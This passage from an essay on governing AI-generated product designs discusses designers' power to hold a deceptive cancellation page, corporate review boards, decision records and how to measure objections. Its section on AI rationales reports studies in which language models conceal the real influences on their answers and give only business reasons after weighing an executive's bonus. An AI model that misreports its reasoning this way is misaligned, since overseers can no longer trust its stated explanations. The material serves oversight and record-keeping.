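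For the pause-only page, that would mean changing how the company measures success. If it judges the product manager on how many members stay, it could stop counting members who tried to leave and couldn't. It could also promise not to hold losses caused by following the cancellation rule against anyone. The manager would then have no reason to defend the page. This is an inference from what product managers say about their incentives, and nobody seems to have tested it in an experiment.

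Leaders can also answer the first objection in front of the team. Edmondson argues that people learn what is safe from what happened to others, and that they watch the leader most closely. If a designer asks in a review where the cancel button is, the leader could add it or give a reason for leaving it out that the designer can dispute. The rest of the team wouldn't learn from a private thank-you because they wouldn't see it. No trial has tested this exact step, but it follows from Edmondson's argument.

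The timing of a leader's opinion may matter too. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a study by Dufresne of anaesthesia teams discussing a simulated emergency. Teams felt less safe when the person leading the discussion made negative judgements, or started arguing for a view in the first ten minutes, even if they balanced it with questions. In a design review, the most senior person could therefore ask what others see before saying whether the page is good. An interview published by AHRQ PSNet, a US government agency's patient-safety site, similarly recommends that leaders set the direction, admit that they don't have all the answers, and ask for help.

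*I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe* cites research in which managers felt more threatened by staff who challenged them than by staff who supported them, and saw the challengers as less loyal. It also cites evidence that people get a better reception when they speak early in a discussion and frame their point constructively. Designers can use this advice, but it also means that a correct objection can fail because of its timing or tone.

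Leaders should not ask for objections they don't intend to consider. Interviewed in *Secret Errors Kill* (Lambert, 2001), Edmondson called an insincere invitation "a charade of participation by the staff" and said it could silence people more effectively than open authoritarianism. If the company has already decided to keep the pause-only page, a review meeting about it will mainly teach designers that reviews are for show. It would be better to tell them the decision and who made it.

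### Is it enough to feel safe?

Critics of psychological safety can fairly say that freedom to speak means little without the power to decide. Amazon is their best example. Many of its staff evidently felt able to object, but executives still withdrew the clearer page.

Edmondson's results are consistent with this. Psychological safety was linked to better performance through what teams did, and the teams she studied could often act on what they learned. Workers who stained furniture could fix the drips themselves, but a designer usually cannot add a cancel button to the live page if the product manager refuses. People spoke more freely in the card game because nothing depended on what they said, so it had the same limit.

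Edmondson did consider whether people also need to believe that speaking up will achieve something, and her survey measured team efficacy, meaning members' confidence that the team can reach its goals. Team efficacy added little to psychological safety as a predictor of the learning behaviour that members reported, though it added something when outside managers rated that behaviour. This is weak evidence against the critics, because the measure covered confidence in the team's ability to do its job, not in one member's ability to change a decision. A team could be confident of hitting its retention target with the pause-only page while a designer who objects to the page doubts that speaking up would change it.

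Designers need to feel able to object, as well as having the power to do so. Raemer's participants were qualified doctors, yet three-quarters of them said nothing to a colleague of the same profession. A designer who has the right to hold back a release may not use it if the last person who did so was left out of the next project. Some bad designs can also be fixed without any power, because nobody wants them. If the AI tool left out the cancel button and the product manager never noticed, one question in a review is enough, provided someone feels able to ask it.

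## Who should be able to stop a design, and how should the dispute be settled?

Anyone who works on a design should be able to hold its release if it seems to break a written guideline, and someone with no sales target at stake should decide within days whether it does. A hold is stronger than advice because the design cannot go out until somebody answers, and safer than a veto because a mistaken objector can be overruled. Nobody seems to have compared these arrangements among designers, so the case for a hold comes from car factories, companies' descriptions of their own review boards, and two incidents reported in the press.

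### Advice, a hold or a veto

When designers can only advise, the product manager hears their objections, decides, and releases the page on schedule. One person answers for the product, and each objection takes only a few minutes. A designer who is wrong does no damage, which matters because most of the overrides in the meal experiment were wrong. But as Amazon's staff found, an unanswered objection has the same effect as a rejected one.

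A hold stops the design until a named person accepts the objection or rejects it and gives a reason. Managers can still reject the objection, but the product manager has a motive to get it resolved quickly.

A hold delays every disputed design, including those where the objector is wrong, but the loss may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose the pause-only page would keep 200 extra members a month, each paying $15. A three-day hold would lose the company about 20 members who were trying to leave, or $300 a month.

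Holds can fail if a busy executive replies "noted, ship it" without reading the objection, or if designers use them to win arguments about taste. A hold on a release also doesn't affect a page that is already live. Switching off a live cancellation page would leave members with no way to cancel, so the company needs a plain fallback page with a working cancel button to use during the dispute.

A veto makes the designer's "no" final. Budd's proposal that designers should be able to reject work that fails their standards comes close to a veto. Creative Bloq's *Why design keeps losing arguments it should be winning*, an opinion piece by a brand consultant, goes further and argues that design needs to become "harder to override". In this account, Apple's success brought designers into the boardroom, but their influence depended on exceptional individuals and often left with them, which is a good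 reason to put designers' authority in writing.

The consultant is mainly concerned with who sets a company's direction, though. A general veto would let one person block a page over its colours. Managers would also find ways around it, since a product manager who expects a veto can build the page without a designer.

| | Designers advise | Designers can hold | Designers can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
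| If nobody answers the objection | The design ships | The design waits | The design is dead |
| Who has the last word | The product manager | A named senior person | The designer |
| Cost in time | Minutes | Hours or days per dispute | No limit |
| Likely failure | Managers ignore the objection | Managers reject it without thinking | Managers stop involving designers |

An absolute veto makes most sense for rules so specific that any two people would agree on whether a page breaks them. For example, the release software could automatically check that every cancellation page has a cancel button, so no designer would have to take the blame for enforcing that rule.

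Designers don't need special authority to stop a draft. Architects at Zaha Hadid, for example, can discard most of their AI-generated images without it because nobody is waiting to release them.

### Toyota's cord

Toyota's assembly-line workers have the best-known authority to stop work. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, which lights a numbered lamp on a board, and a supervisor hurries over. The line keeps moving until it reaches the end of that job, which Toyota calls the fixed position, according to the company's 1992 booklet as quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). Lean Blog estimates elsewhere that this gives the supervisor perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. The line stops automatically unless the supervisor solves the problem and pulls the cord again in time.

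People often describe the cord as a stop button. When a reader asked on Toyota UK's *Andon* page whether pulling it stops the line or only raises an alert, the company replied that both were essentially correct.

The worker therefore only has to ask for help, which takes less courage than deciding to halt a factory. If the problem isn't solved, the line stops by default.

The system needs people who have time to respond when a designer holds a release. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a tour of a plant with about one team leader for every eight workers. Workers pulled the cords almost constantly, but the visitors saw the line stop only once. If nobody has time to answer designers, their holds will last much longer than Toyota's, and managers will soon want to abolish them.

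Having a cord doesn't mean that people use it. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) cites a BBC report that workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant pulled theirs twice. The Toyota figure is uncertain, because Gemba Academy, a training firm, cites the plant's virtual tour for an average of 5,000 pulls a day. The two Toyota counts may cover different things, since workers also pull the cord when they run short of parts.

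Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, blames fear and mistrust at Ford. Graban argues that pulling the cord immediately draws attention to the worker, because a lamp shows the station number and a supervisor walks over, while the harm from letting a defect pass falls on someone else later. Graban thinks the real test is how the supervisor reacts when a worker is wrong twice in a row. This is a consultant's interpretation of two numbers, but it is consistent with Edmondson's research.

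Everyone on an assembly line agrees that a loose bolt is a fault, and the team leader gains nothing by leaving it loose. But the product manager may want the pause-only page. Toyota's cord would work well if the AI tool had left out the cancel button by accident, but if the omission was deliberate, someone has to judge between two people who disagree.

### Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses

Microsoft has a procedure for such judgements, but it covers AI systems, not ordinary screens. The training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* explains how the company reviews "sensitive uses", meaning AI projects that could seriously harm people.

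Any employee, including salespeople, can use a central tool to report a project they think qualifies. The report goes to a local Responsible AI Champ, whose job includes explaining the company's AI policies to colleagues. The Champ gathers the facts with the project team and the central Office of Responsible AI, then looks for a past case that settles the question. If there is none, a working group of experts considers the question. Harder cases go to a committee called Aether, which advises the Senior Leadership Team. That team decides the novel, high-impact cases.

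In the module's example, a law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, check people into prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The working group refused the first use because the technology was not mature enough to limit the harm from its mistakes. It allowed a trial of the two prison uses, with human control and staff training. Microsoft explained its concerns to the agency, which dropped its plan to use face recognition at traffic stops.

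So the reviewers can say no, and Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company says it has declined to build other applications too. It is less clear how binding a refusal is. According to the module, teams "were advised to not proceed" with certain projects, which makes the refusals sound advisory. The company's Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022) was firmer, requiring teams to report sensitive uses and follow any additional requirements from the review. The police customer backed down, so the example doesn't show what happens when someone insists.

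Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. These figures don't show how many projects the reviewers stopped or how long people waited for an answer.

By 2026 Microsoft had rewritten its standard, so the route in the training module may be out of date. The report describes a Responsible AI Council that holds quarterly oversight meetings. The company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council, and its other members are vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales. People this senior can enforce a refusal, but they also run the divisions whose projects come up for review.

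The pause-only page would probably never reach this review. The current criteria cover serious effects on a person's legal status or life opportunities, significant physical or psychological injury, and restrictions on human rights. An unwanted $15 monthly charge meets none of these criteria. The live page also contains no AI. A company that expects its AI ethics board to catch deceptive designs should check whether the board sees them.

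Design teams could easily adopt Microsoft's practice of having employees answer a small set of factual questions about each generative AI release. The answers determine which requirements the project must meet, based on its level of risk. The single question "Can someone join, pay or leave here?" might sort most screens by risk.

### IBM's ethics board

IBM created an AI Ethics Board in 2019, now called the Responsible Technology Board. In a report on the board's first five years, IBM (2024) says each business unit has representatives, called AI Ethics Focal Points, who are the first to assess a proposed use of AI. They deal with the simpler risks themselves and forward other projects to the board, which reports to a committee of senior leaders. This sorting speeds up low-risk projects, according to a Gartner study summarised in IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*.

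The board seems to have gained authority over time. IBM originally committed to a board that would "discuss, advise and guide", according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, while the 2024 report gives the board's mission as "governance and decision-making". But the report mostly describes how the board and the Focal Points attach safeguards to projects. It gives no count of cases and no example of a refusal, so an outsider can't tell whether the board has ever stopped anything that a business unit badly wanted.

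Its members come from many parts of the company. The eight quoted in the report work in areas such as privacy, research, public policy, product management and sustainability, and none has a design title.

The board's most useful feature for designers is that all employees can see the results of its reviews, according to IBM (2023). A designer who can find last year's ruling on a similar page doesn't have to argue the case from scratch.

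The table compares these structures with the escalation at Amazon in 2019 over the Prime sign-up page.

| | Who can start it | Who decides | Does a refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's cord | Any worker on the line | The team leader, within one work cycle | Yes, the line stops |
| Microsoft's sensitive-use review | Any employee | Experts, or senior leaders in novel cases | On paper, for the project team |
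| IBM's board | Focal Points forward cases | The board, under a senior committee | Unclear |
| Amazon's escalation | The organisation that lost the first argument | A senior vice president | Yes, but it was the clearer page that the executive refused |

By the companies' own descriptions, only Toyota's procedure has a time limit and a set outcome when time runs out. Both features are easy to copy, and Amazon's designers needed them.

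### Figma switches off its own AI tool

Companies can stop a design quickly when nobody wants to defend it. At its annual conference in June 2024, Figma presented Make Designs, a feature that turned a written request into app screens. On 1 July Andy Allen, the head of an app studio, posted pictures of the weather apps it had designed for him. He had tried three times, and each result was close to a copy of Apple's app, as iPhone in Canada's *AI Design Tool Axes Feature that Cloned Apple’s Weather App* (2024) reported.

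Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, replied that the company had found the cause within hours and would disable the feature until the team had checked everything. He also took the blame for "pushing our team hard to hit a deadline" and for not insisting on better quality checks, according to 404 Media's *Figma Disables AI App Design Tool After It Copied Apple’s Weather App*.

Figma disputed one part of the criticism, Allen's suggestion that the tool was heavily trained on existing apps. Field denied that Figma had trained it on app designs or customers' files, Fast Company Middle East reported. The company later explained that ordinary language models had been arranging components from two design systems built for the tool. Staff had reviewed these systems carefully during development, but in the week before the conference they added new components and example screens that they "simply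 didn't vet carefully enough", according to AppleInsider's *Figma's AI duplication of Apple designs due to a lack of vetting*. The feature later returned as First Draft.

This case was easy to settle because the fault was public and embarrassing, the person who could stop the feature wanted to, and Figma lost little by withdrawing something it had just launched. Field described a failure to check, not an objection that someone had overruled. A deceptive page that raises revenue is much harder to withdraw.

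An early review did not protect Figma from material added in the final week. AI tools make late changes even easier because anyone can regenerate a screen after a colleague has approved it, so an approval should lapse when the design changes.

### Did Amazon require senior approval for AI-assisted code?

The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes (summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*). Amazon says this is false.

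*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents at Amazon's online shop in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout. An internal document prepared for a meeting about them named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. According to the Financial Times, which saw two versions of the document, that reference was gone before the meeting.

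Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the same denial about senior sign-off.

Other outlets described a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset". It would add what an Amazon executive called "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 systems that directly affect customers, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Amazon has denied a rule that depends on whether an engineer used AI, but its statement does not mention the reset, so it leaves open whether the company tightened checks on its most important systems.

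The second kind of rule is probably better. Amazon and a newspaper could not agree on which incidents AI had caused, and a hold that applied only to AI-generated pages would lead to the same dispute, because the product manager could say that the tool had only suggested the layout. It is easy to settle whether a page is a cancellation page. The audit of shop components also supports this rule, since the risk depended mostly on the kind of screen.

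Unlike a hold, a sign-off rule makes every change wait until somebody approves it, so it works even when everyone is too frightened to object. But the senior people who approve changes become a bottleneck, and they may stop looking closely. It seems sensible to require sign-off for a few risky kinds of page, such as sign-up, payment and cancellation, and to rely on holds for the rest.

Seniority is also a better qualification for some approvals than for others. A senior engineer has probably seen more outages than a junior one and has no incentive to approve a change that might cause another. A senior product manager has seen more cancellation pages, but may also have a larger retention target, and so more reason to approve a page that makes cancelling difficult.

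### What NIST and ISO ask for

Two widely used standards cover roles and escalation, and neither says that a designer must be able to stop anything.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and Microsoft says it organises its own work around these. Under "govern", an organisation should document who is responsible for which AI risks and how those people communicate, and its executives should take responsibility for decisions about risk. Under "manage", somebody should decide whether an AI system should go ahead, and the organisation should have people and procedures for switching off a system that departs from its intended use.

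ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation, and outside auditors can certify companies against it. It applies to companies that use AI systems as well as those that build them, so a company that designs its screens with an AI tool could adopt it. Top management has to assign responsibilities and the authority to carry them out. One of its listed controls is a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system. The accompanying guidance recommends giving the people who receive these reports the power to investigate and resolve them and a way to escalate them promptly to management. It also recommends protecting people who report concerns from reprisals.

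A company could meet most of these requirements, with a reporting channel, a responsible executive and a chart of roles, and still publish the pause-only page while the report about it sat in a queue. The standards let each company decide how long an answer may take and what happens to the design in the meantime. Designers can still make good use of them, because a company that advertises its certificate will find it awkward to explain why nobody answered a reported concern. The legal duties of human oversight are separate.

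### Works councils and unions

Staff can also gain a collective say over AI tools, and in some countries that say is binding. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and an employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. Many AI tools can do this because they log what people type. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021, employers have also had to inform the council about planned uses of AI, and the council can bring in an expert to assess them.

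This power covers how a tool treats staff, not what the company makes with it. A works council could insist that a design tool doesn't rank designers by speed, which would indirectly help anyone who wants time to object, but it could not use the same right to demand a cancel button in the company's product. The power has other limits. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from allowing ChatGPT, partly because staff used it through their own accounts and the employer could not see what they did.

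Union contracts can go further and set rules for how the work is done. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios barred companies from requiring writers to use generative AI and required them to tell writers when material they provided was AI-generated. Designers could ask for similar terms. A right to know which parts of a page came from AI would help them question those parts, and a right to refuse the tool would protect those who want to sketch first. But the writers won these terms after a long strike by a strong union, and designers at most technology companies have no union to bargain for them.

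A company without a works council could still copy the conciliation committee. Neither side picks the chair alone, and the committee's ruling is binding.

### One dispute from start to finish

This procedure is an untested illustration. Suppose the company has adopted the guideline that members can leave in as few steps as they took to join. An AI tool has produced the pause-only page, and the product manager plans to release it on Tuesday. A designer sees it on Monday morning.

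| Step | Who acts | Deadline | If they miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | Anyone who has seen the page | Before release | The page ships |
| Reply | The product manager | End of Monday | The hold continues |
| Review | An independent reviewer | End of Tuesday | The next reviewer on the list takes over |
| Decision, with written reasons | The head of product | End of Wednesday | The hold continues |
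| Appeal | Either side | End of Thursday | The decision stands |
| Ruling on the appeal | Two executives from other departments | End of the next Monday | The hold continues |

To object, the designer writes three lines naming the page, the guideline it violates, and what would fix it. The release software then blocks only that page, and nobody has to approve the hold. The rest of the week's work goes out, and members keep seeing the old cancellation page.

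If the tool left out the cancel button and the product manager never noticed, the dispute ends with the manager's reply, probably within hours. Here the product manager refuses, arguing that the page is only a test and that members can always cancel by phone.

The reviewer is taken in turn from a list of researchers, designers and support staff on other teams, so neither side chooses them. Their pay doesn't depend on subscriptions. They decide only whether the page breaks the guideline. To do this, they try to cancel and count the steps. Joining took two clicks but cancelling takes a phone call, so the page breaks the guideline. That finding is binding unless an appeal overturns it.

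**Decision.** The head of product chooses how to fix the breach. They can put a cancel button beside the pause button or send the page back for a redesign, but they can't release it as it is. The head of product probably has a retention target too, but that does less harm here because the reviewer has already ruled on the breach. If the reviewer had found no breach, the head of product could have released the page on Wednesday, and the mistaken objection would have delayed it by one day.

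The written reasons for a decision need only a few sentences covering the guideline, the reviewer's finding, the decision and who made it. Both sides get a copy, and another goes into the company's decision record, where any employee can find it when a similar dispute comes up.

The product manager appeals, arguing that the guideline shouldn't apply to tests. The company's top lawyer and its head of customer support, who had no part in the first decision, hear the case. They can uphold that decision or ask the chief executive for an exception. An exception needs an end date, the chief executive's signature, and a sentence admitting that the company is breaking its own guideline.

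If everyone meets their deadlines, a hold lasts at most six working days. That is a long time for a team that releases every day, and some managers will object, but they can shorten the hold by fixing the page on Monday.

The procedure unduly favours objections that match a written rule. A company could allow a shorter hold, perhaps one day, for an objection that cites no guideline. The head of product would reply to it, without involving a reviewer. If the same kind of worry keeps coming up, the guidelines probably need a new rule to cover it.

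The power to stop a design also depends on there being a release to hold, and there is none when an AI agent rewrites the live page by itself. Microsoft's 2026 report describes controls that make an agent wait for a person's approval before a sensitive or irreversible action, and that let administrators block it entirely. A company could use these controls on its sign-up, payment and cancellation pages, so that an agent's changes go through the same steps as anyone else's.

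A company of ten people has nobody independent to list as a reviewer. It could ask a designer at another company, who could check in about five minutes whether members can cancel their membership from this page.

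## What should a company record, and how can it tell whether objections work?

A company should record what it asked the AI for, what the AI produced, and who accepted the result and why, along with every objection and the response to it. To tell whether objections work, it should estimate how many faulty designs still reach customers, because the number of overrides alone is a poor measure.

Most research on these records comes from outside design, including content moderation, programming and a survey of people who work with algorithmic systems. The advice on measuring objections relies more on arithmetic than on trials.

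### A page that nobody decided on

Responsibility for AI-generated work can disappear even when everyone does their job. Ramalingam and colleagues describe a process in which the AI generates a design, a designer reviews it and a stakeholder approves it, but nobody decides what the design should do, for whom, and why.

A company could easily approve the pause-only cancellation page this way. The product manager asks for a cancellation page and approves one that looks right, and the designer checks the type and spacing. Neither considers whether members should be able to cancel from that page, because it already seems complete. A log of approvals would list both names but wouldn't show that neither person had decided to leave out the option to cancel.

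Ramalingam and colleagues also warn against leaving the market to judge designs by relying on customers to abandon bad ones. That wouldn't work here, because members who can't work out how to leave look the same in the figures as satisfied customers. They want designers to keep "an auditable trail of intentions" instead, but don't specify what it should contain.

### What to put in the record

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a test for any record of a disputed decision. A reader who has only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it does and doesn't allow, repeat it (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses, including two that are easy to forget: what the decision does not establish, and what has to stay true for it to remain valid. An approver who checked only the brand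 colours should write that down, or colleagues may assume the page passed every check.

When an AI model shapes a decision, the record also needs technical details. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends keeping the model's name and version, the exact input, the settings, and the rule that turned the output into an action. For a design tool, the exact input includes instructions the user doesn't see, often called the system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that the model's developer, the company that builds a product on it and the customer who adapts that product can all add instructions. It recommends logging every change to these instructions, with the reason, the author and the approver. A company that buys its design tool may be unable to see the supplier's instructions, in which case it should record them as "unknown".

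This invented record follows the dispute over the pause-only page to its end.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Screen generator 4.2, default settings, Friday 15:10 |
| Prompt | "Create a cancellation page for our monthly membership" |
| Hidden instructions | Company template 14, by the growth team: "Use our brand style. Favour designs that keep members subscribed." Supplier's instructions: unknown |
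| Business goal given to the AI | Lose fewer members (from the template; the product manager didn't type it) |
| What members must be able to do here | Blank |
| AI's stated rationale | "A pause option gives members flexibility." Nobody has verified this |
| Rejected alternatives | Two other layouts, both without a cancel button |
| Approver | Product manager, Friday. Checked wording and brand style, but not the cancellation guideline |
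| Objection | Designer, Monday: "Members can't cancel here. Our guideline says they can leave in as few steps as they took to join. Add a cancel button." |
| Reply | Product manager, Monday: "This is only a test, and members can cancel by phone." |
| Finding | Reviewer, Tuesday: joining takes two clicks and cancelling takes a phone call, so the page breaks the guideline |
| Decision | Head of product, Wednesday: add a "Cancel membership" button beside the pause button. The guideline has no exception for tests |
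| Appeal | Product manager, Thursday. The top lawyer and the head of customer support rejected it the next Monday |
| Limits | Covers this version only. Any change to the page needs a new approval |

The blank field shows which decision was missing. The record also shows that the pressure to keep members came from a template another team wrote. Adding a button fixes one page, but the template will influence every new cancellation page until someone changes it.

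The software can fill in the technical rows. People would write about a dozen short sentences, most of which are needed only because of the dispute. They should write each entry when they make the decision because, as Brandes points out, a reader can't tell a later account from a rationalisation.

Software can check that nobody left a field empty, but not that the entries are useful or true. Brandes made 164 versions of three invented records, each with one fault. The record format's own check rejected all 51 that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, which had faults such as an emptied field or a record dated 90 days after the decision. Brandes wrote additional checks to catch those faults.

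Organisations do fill such forms with stock phrases. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and Brandes examined 25 published statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A language model classified the statements and Brandes checked its work, so the count is approximate. Still, a company that requires written reasons should expect entries like "meets our standards" and have someone send them back.

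No team could write a full record for every detail of every generated screen. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) notes that software teams that keep decision records by hand do so only for major choices. It describes a system that automatically records smaller assumptions while an AI writes code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) presents an agent that asks the programmer to make decisions during the work and ties each answer to a specification of how the code should behave. A design tool could similarly ask "Can members cancel from this page?" before drawing anything, so that somebody has to decide. A company could require the full record for sign-up, payment and cancellation pages, and rely on automatic logs for the rest.

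### The AI's reasons may not be the real ones

In the audit of shop components, the models' written explanations helped the labellers learn what a component would do, but a model's account of why it chose a design is less reliable.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Before each model answered, they inserted a reason to leave out an obvious choice into its written reasoning. One inserted reason for leaving out Einstein was hatred of humans. Across 50 such questions, the models usually left out an item they had almost always included before. When asked why, they gave the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. Otherwise they gave unrelated explanations, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists. With milder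 inserted reasons, they gave the inserted reason in 14% to 71% of cases.

The text a model writes before answering seems to contain more evidence of what influenced the answer than the answer itself does. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a suggested answer. When a hint had changed the answer, a keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the preliminary texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A company should therefore save any preliminary text the tool provides, along with the final answer.

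So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, studied a situation closer to the cancellation page, in which somebody benefits from a business target. Eight models advised a fictional company on cutting investments. Some models reported to the chief executive, who would earn a bonus if short-term profit reached a target. When the forecast fell just short of it, those models' advice moved 8.1 percentage points towards cutting, compared with 4.3 points for models reporting to an outside auditor. The difference is modest and could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

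One of So and Imas's examples matters more for record-keeping. In its preliminary text, a model calculated that ending a research programme would secure the bonus, and wrote that the bonus should not be the main reason for doing so. It then recommended ending the programme and gave the chief executive only business reasons. They caution that this one pair of texts can't establish why the two differ.

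*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody should treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation without further checks. It also cites a warning that experiments with hints can overstate the problem. None of these experiments involved design, and they used models older than the best available in late 2026.

A company can test the stated rationale for a design by changing the input. It could generate the cancellation page ten times with the instruction to keep members subscribed and ten times without it. If the cancel button appears only in the versions without the instruction, the instruction probably caused the omission, whatever the rationale. The test takes a few minutes, and the result belongs in the record.

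### Why a template is not enough

A good template can still go unused, or people can fill it in without any effect on the product. Wong (2025) argues in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* that researchers have produced plenty of tools for ethical design, but most assume that the person using them has the power to change the product.

Wong's example is Francine, who worked on user experience at a large business-software company. In 2018 she told Wong that she and her colleagues had learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families at a border. The client had asked for help with its software. Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter objecting to the work, and she felt her immediate manager supported them. A chief officer in effect told them to do their jobs, worrying that otherwise anyone could stop work over personal values. The company hired an outside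 contractor to help the client.

Wong calls for infrastructure, meaning the processes, relationships, standards and upkeep that let a system go on working. Several of Wong's suggestions would help make decision records last:

- The company can build the record into a process that people already have to follow. Fairness advocates at some companies have attached their questions to compulsory privacy reviews.
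- Performance reviews can credit the people who maintain guidelines and answer colleagues' questions, since this work often goes unnoticed.
- Staff can build networks of allies, so that an objection doesn't depend on one brave person.
- Advocates can help write outside standards. The US government's AI risk framework names user-experience experts among the people to involve, which gives designers something to cite when a team leaves them out.

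Wong's paper makes an argument and does not test these measures. Francine's story also shows a limit to them. Her objection reached the top of the company and was refused, so better infrastructure might only have brought the refusal sooner. She had no rule to support her objection. The executive's worry about personal values was reasonable, and a company can address it by limiting binding objections to those based on written guidelines. A searchable record of past rulings would also survive the reorganisations that break up designers' working relationships.

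### Who may read the records?

Colleagues need to see past decisions to learn from them, but detailed records can expose the people they describe. In *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Twenty-three said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described people changing large amounts of data to fit their targets and changing it back after the audit.

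However, 50 of the 58 people who said record-keeping had changed their organisation called the changes positive. Chappidi and colleagues recruited online and mostly reached people with no more than five years' experience, so their survey shows these problems occur but not how common they are in design teams.

Wong adds that people who raise ethical concerns may not want managers to see all of their work, because they could lose their reputation or job. A company could let all staff read the guideline, the finding, the decision, the reasons and the name of the person who decided, but let only the team and the reviewers see who objected. It could also bar managers from using prompts, rejected drafts or failed objections to rate anyone, because designers shouldn't have to explain at a pay review the bad layouts they generated on the way to a good one.

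Blame is hard to avoid, because a record exists partly to show who was responsible. The record should name the person who made each decision, not everyone who worked on the file. If people expect to be punished for honest mistakes, they will write vague entries.

Managers may also write less because a court could read what they write. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a law firm's guide, explains that US courts treat AI prompts and outputs like other electronic records. In one case, a court refused to protect a spreadsheet of employees' ChatGPT prompts from disclosure, even though the company's lawyers had supposedly asked for it. A cautious executive who has seen Amazon's internal messages quoted in a lawsuit might prefer to discuss decisions by phone.

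Google went much further to avoid written records. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* quotes a 2008 memo asking staff to "think twice before you write about hot topics", and training that advised them to chat "off the record" instead of sending an email. In 2024 the judge in a separate case about Google's search business was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid a paper trail, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'*. But the judge, having found Google liable without the missing chats, imposed no penalty for them, which could encourage other companies to avoid written evidence.

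The best protection is a minimum record that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to write. The software automatically saves the prompt, the output and the approver, and it holds the release until the decision-maker enters a reason. Someone also has to check how long the system keeps the logs. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a New York Times employee believed the newspaper kept its AI logs for a year, but the system deleted them after 90 days. No template can prevent managers from discussing their real reasons aloud and entering different ones.

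### Two teams with the same override rate

A company that keeps records can easily count how often its designers override the AI. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 generated screens.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty screens | 550 | 200 |
| Faulty screens the team catches | 220 (40%) | 185 (92.5%) |
| Sound screens it wrongly rejects | 45 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| Total overrides | 265 | 265 |
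| Faulty screens that ship | 330 | 15 |

Both teams have an override rate of 26.5%, and both ship 735 screens. But 45% of the screens Team A ships are faulty, compared with 2% of Team B's.

The override rate depends on the share of screens that are faulty (*p*), the share of faulty screens that the team catches (*c*), and the share of sound screens that it wrongly rejects (*w*).

Override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

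The rate for Team A is 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.265, and for Team B it is 0.20 × 0.925 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.265. A rise in the rate could mean that the tool has got worse or that the reviewers have become more careful or fussier. Setting a target for the rate would be worse still, because a team could meet it by rejecting good screens.

Counting only correct overrides does not solve the problem, because Team A would look better than Team B even though it ships 22 times as many faulty screens. Team A was right in 220 of its 265 overrides (83%), and Team B in 185 of 265 (70%). Team A's reviewers see so many faulty screens that even careless objections are often correct.

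### Better measures

The most direct measure is the share of released screens that are faulty. Reviewers from another team could check 50 released screens at random, without knowing who approved them. They would find about 22 faulty screens from Team A and about one from Team B. Even a small sample would reveal a difference that large, if the reviewers can recognise the faults.

A company can measure how many problems a team catches by planting faults. Software testers have long added defects to a program on purpose and counted how many their tests find, and Brandes tested the record checks the same way. The experiments with CritiqueCrew, the AI critic, applied the idea to design. A company could put faulty screens into the normal review queue, preferably with omissions that people tend to overlook, such as a missing cancel button. It would need many of them, because if a team catches eight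 out of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%.

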